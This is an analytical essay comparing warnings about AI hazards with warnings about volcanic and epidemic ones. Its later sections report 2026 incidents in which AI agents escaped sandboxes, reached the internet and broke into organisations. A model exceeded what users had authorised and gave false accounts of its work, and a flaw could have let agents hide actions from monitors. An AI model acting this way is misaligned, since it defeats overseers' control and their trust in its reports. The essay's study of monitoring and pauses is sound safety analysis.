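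If METR discovered during a training run that the monitoring does not work, it could still only tell OpenAI and, later, the public. The American nuclear regulator rarely used its power to close a reactor, but the threat of an order brought Davis-Besse's shutdown forward by six weeks. The evaluators have no comparable threat, because a company that ignores the accord breaks no law. Of the measures under way at OpenAI, only the injunction that California is seeking could force the company to change, and the state has to win its case first.

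## Objections to dividing hazards into natural and human-made

Dividing hazards into natural ones, which nobody owns, and human-made ones, which somebody profits from, is too simple. Businesses put pressure on volcanologists too. The maker of a hazard can sometimes stop it, but volcanologists cannot stop an eruption. A company may also have reasons to exaggerate a danger, and an AI model may be copied so widely that nobody controls it.

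### A volcano warning in a ski resort

Mammoth Lakes, a ski resort in eastern California, lies beside Long Valley, a crater that formed in a violent eruption about 760,000 years ago. Four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 shook the area in May 1980, and scientists soon found that the valley floor was rising. Swarms of smaller earthquakes followed. On 28 May 1982 the US Geological Survey issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, according to its *Tilt measurements at Long Valley caldera, California, May-August 1982* (1982).

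A notice was the lowest of three levels, below a watch and a warning. It meant that scientists would monitor the area more closely and that residents should make ordinary preparations, such as an evacuation plan. But residents first read about the notice in a newspaper, at the start of a holiday weekend. In a Los Angeles Times opinion article, *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn't erupt in 1982* (2022), Todd Balf writes that tourism collapsed, dozens of businesses reportedly closed, and estate agents claimed that sales had fallen by as much as half. He also writes that restaurants and hotels put up signs saying geologists were not welcome, and that an estate agent told David Hill, who led the monitoring, that somebody would put a bomb in his car.

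The warning probably did not cause all these losses. The figures for property sales came from people with a grievance, and the earthquakes also kept visitors away, as the Los Angeles Times (1995) acknowledged. Still, the scientists had good reason to think a second warning would be unpopular.

In January 1983 a large swarm of earthquakes reminded US Geological Survey scientists of those before the 1980 eruption of Mount St Helens, and they nearly raised their hazard notice for Mammoth to a watch. In the spring of 1984 the Survey's leaders replaced the three alert levels with two, one informal and one formal. That summer they declared that an eruption posed no immediate threat to the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth* quotes anonymous government scientists who complained that nobody had consulted them. One noted that the change came just as merchants and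 construction companies were complaining about the notice. Gary Flynn, a local politician, readily admitted that he and others had lobbied the Survey with letters and phone calls.

Dallas Peck, the Survey's director, acknowledged the letters but said they "did not sway us". He explained that the old scale came from weather forecasting and worked for hurricanes, which people can see coming, but less well for eruptions. This is a sensible reason for changing a scale, and by then the earthquakes had become less frequent and the ground was moving less. But it doesn't explain why the people who knew Long Valley best had no say. The lobbying may have worked, but the evidence for that is mostly the timing.

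Its effect on the town's preparations is clearer. The county and state built a second road out of Mammoth Lakes in case an eruption blocked the first. No signs in town directed drivers to it, and the one small marker called it the "Mammoth Lakes Scenic Loop". Flynn said he came up with the name because he didn't want people to start asking about volcanoes. He trusted sheriff's deputies to direct traffic in an emergency. He also trusted the Survey, which he blamed for the town's losses, to give plenty of warning, but the scientists were much less sure they could.

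### SARS and reports from outside government

Commercial pressure also delayed the warning about SARS, a severe lung disease that appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002 and eventually killed more than 700 people. Chinese officials at first concealed the outbreak because they feared for local trade and the area's image, while people in Guangdong spread the news by text message and over the internet. Doctors elsewhere recognised the disease only in late February 2003, when staff at a hospital in Hanoi fell ill. Within two weeks the World Health Organization (WHO) knew of similar outbreaks in Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto, according to its *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (May 2003). Investigators traced them all to a hotel in Hong Kong.

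China had broken no international rule by keeping quiet. *China Confronts ‘New World Order’* points out that the International Health Regulations of 1969, then still in force, required governments to report only diseases on a fixed list. That list could not include a new disease. The Chinese government began to report openly in April 2003 and had the epidemic under control by June, using mass quarantine and isolation.

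The revised regulations of 2005 allowed WHO to receive reports from sources other than governments, so a doctor or journalist could warn WHO without going through officials who might want to hide an outbreak. Davies (2017), in *Infectious Disease Outbreak Response*, argues that WHO has struggled to protect its right to receive such reports. The right does little good if people who know about an outbreak are too frightened to report it.

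Commercial pressure can delay, soften or suppress a warning about a natural hazard. But it does not make an eruption larger, and nobody in Mammoth Lakes could alter the magma to make the Survey's measurements look safe. The town could only increase the number of people exposed to an eruption. By the time the Survey withdrew its notice, developers were planning a new ski bowl, a golf course and a high-rise hotel.

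This reply works less well for SARS, because the officials' silence enlarged the hazard by giving the virus time to spread. But the officials gained nothing from the extra cases. They hid the disease because it was bad for business, and each new patient made it harder to hide. An AI company, by contrast, has a reason to enlarge the hazard as well as to keep quiet about it.

### Owners that can stop

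The maker of an AI model can experiment on it and examine its inner workings, whereas volcanologists cannot set off a small eruption to see what happens. The maker can also stop, as AI companies did several times in 2026, but this option helps the public only if the maker is willing to use it.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face and its early evidence about Astra's skill at cyberattacks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

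OpenAI also installed detectors that examine its models' internal activity at every word fragment they produce and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20 per cent of the computing it uses to run the models being watched. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule favours stopping when there is doubt, whereas at Davis-Besse the regulator's staff believed they needed proof of a leak before they could close the reactor.

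On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

OpenAI's next pause followed another escape on 20 September, when an agent in training that should have had no internet access got round the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI then took about two and a half hours to stop the run. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alarm, the response took about five times as long as it should have. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other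 use of them that involved tools.

During the pause, OpenAI ran an experiment in which teams of agents tried to break out of its research systems. They found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a program that many websites use to compress data. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

That figure is OpenAI's own, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired all the weaknesses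 affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 28 September OpenAI also said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had escaped eight days earlier. OpenAI had planned to release Astra in October, but in internal tests the model went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and it sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which training the model to give up less easily on hard tasks also made it more likely to go too far (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In July OpenAI had described the same problem in another model, which kept looking for ways out of its sandbox where earlier models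 had stopped and returned to the user.

### What the pauses cost

These decisions went against OpenAI's immediate interest. It was competing with Anthropic for business customers and seeking new investment, and it went without its planned October model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the company shelved its predecessor and days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

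The training pauses are better evidence of restraint than the withheld release. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is dangerous, but few businesses would want it handling their accounts, so there was also a commercial reason to withhold it. The pauses stopped work that customers would never have seen. However, they came after agents had escaped, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart.

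Stopping also works better for AI than for geothermal wells, where earthquakes continued after the pumps were turned off. A halted training run does not keep making the model more capable. But the developer's finished models remain in use, and so do other developers' models. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made the point about other developers in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him and reports that AI companies were asking for such a slowdown.

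*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how much competition affects the pace of AI progress. In the model, three competing labs get through a period of very rapid progress in 18 months, but take 69 months if they all follow a common rule on how much of their effort goes into research. These numbers are illustrative and depend on the paper's assumptions, but they suggest why one company's two-week pause may have little effect on the overall pace.

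*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a similar position. Pairs of participants raced each other, choosing between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more at once and brought faster progress, but they raised a participant's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing. The researchers varied the size of that risk. As the title indicates, falling behind drove participants to act unsafely. A laboratory game leaves out a great deal, including harm to people outside the game, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a company will stop as readily when it is losing.

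### Warnings that may be exaggerated

The earlier cases mostly involve owners who played down a danger. Axios observes that AI companies have also spent years warning that their technology could become extraordinarily dangerous, while their business grew enormously. A company that announces its model is alarmingly good at hacking is also telling customers that the model is highly capable. The announcement may also lead a government to restrict competitors, or a competitor to slow down.

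Researchers can exaggerate too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares claims that AI models scheme against people with earlier claims that apes had learned language. It criticizes much of the evidence for scheming as anecdotal. In one famous example, OpenAI claimed in its report on GPT-4 that the model had tried to hire an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA and had pretended to be blind. Journalists and other academics then retold such findings as stronger evidence than they were. This criticism concerns how people report tests, and it does not show that the models are safe.

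*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), explains how suspicion of exaggeration could prevent a response to a real danger. In the model, two competing AI labs each have an early-warning system whose readings the other cannot see. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to its rival.

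In the paper's first result, each of two labs fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even a compelling warning does not lead the two to act together. The labs may keep these high thresholds even when both would be better off with lower ones. The paper calls this *hysteresis*, a term for situations in which a system's present state depends on its past.

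Here is an example of how such a trap could arise, with invented numbers. Suppose each of two labs would lose 100 in a disaster that a safety project would prevent. A lab that does the project alone loses 30, because its rival overtakes it, but if both take part, each loses only 10. The project is worthwhile for a lab acting alone only if the chance of disaster is above 30 per cent, but worthwhile for both together above 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, both labs should want a joint project, but neither will do the project alone.

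The labs could solve this by sharing their readings if they trusted each other. But a lab whose instruments showed a 5 per cent risk might claim 40 per cent, hoping its rival would do the project alone and fall behind. The rival knows this, so it discounts whatever it hears, including honest warnings.

The paper's second result is that a lab can undermine trust in everything the labs share if it discloses only its most alarming evidence to make a warning sound more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. But a rival who can nearly verify a dangerous ability may have nearly built it, so the most credible warnings could come late.

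These results follow from assumptions about what the labs want and know, and the paper does not test them on real companies. It assumes two labs, private evidence and a safety project that slows its owner down in the race. Real AI development involves more companies, governments and outside evaluators, any of whom might end the deadlock or complicate it. The paper also uses the model to assess whether labs could manipulate existing warning systems, and proposes a simplified way of scoring warnings, based on a published safety case about scheming.

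The possibility of exaggeration does not make AI companies more like volcano observatories. Hill received threats for issuing a mild warning that no eruption followed. Scientists can also suffer for warning too little. An Italian court convicted six of manslaughter after an earthquake killed more than 300 people in 2009, although an appeal court later cleared them. Unlike AI companies, the Survey's scientists were not selling what they warned about and had no rival products to hold back, though alarm may bring observatories money, since the Survey did expand its monitoring at Long Valley.

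An owner with reasons both to overstate and to understate a hazard needs checking even more than one that only hides bad news. Outsiders have partly checked OpenAI's warning about Astra. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found the model more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint. This makes the warning harder to dismiss as advertising, though the finding comes from simulations rather than attacks on real systems.

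### Models that nobody can recall

A trained AI model is made up of numbers called *weights*. Once a company publishes them, as DeepSeek does, it cannot recall the copies. The hazard then has no single owner, and in that respect is more like a virus than a reactor.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes such models as impossible to safeguard, and raises the concern that AI is increasing the number of people who could develop dangerous pathogens. "Impossible" may be too strong, since a developer can try to leave dangerous material out of the training data. But any safeguard has to be in place before the model is published, and still work however people later modify it.

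The comparison with a virus has limits. A virus copies itself in people who didn't choose to be infected, whereas somebody normally has to choose to copy a model and find a computer that can run it. On the other hand, SARS patients recovered or died, so health workers could end the epidemic by isolating people while they were infectious. A model file can still work after years on a disk, and its owners have no symptoms that would help anyone find them.

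Publishing a model's weights also removes one of the main obstacles to independent detection, because anyone with enough computing power can test the model without the developer's permission, as often as they like and with the safeguards removed. Two teams can test the same version and compare results. But by the time they find a dangerous ability, nobody can stop its spread, and people can only limit the harm, for example by repairing the software that the model could attack.

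The best reply is that a developer controlled the published model when control mattered most, before its release. The developer built it, decided how thoroughly to test it and chose to release it, perhaps to win users or weaken a competitor. No one makes these choices for a natural virus. The developer also controls its next model until it publishes that one too. The division between natural and human-made hazards therefore holds before publication and becomes much weaker afterwards.

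Openness might even slow the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if every lab immediately publishes everything it discovers, the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because none of them can get ahead and each bears the full danger of its own research. But this requires every lab to take part, and in practice some companies publish their weights while others keep theirs secret. A secretive lab can then learn from its rivals' published work and still hope to win.
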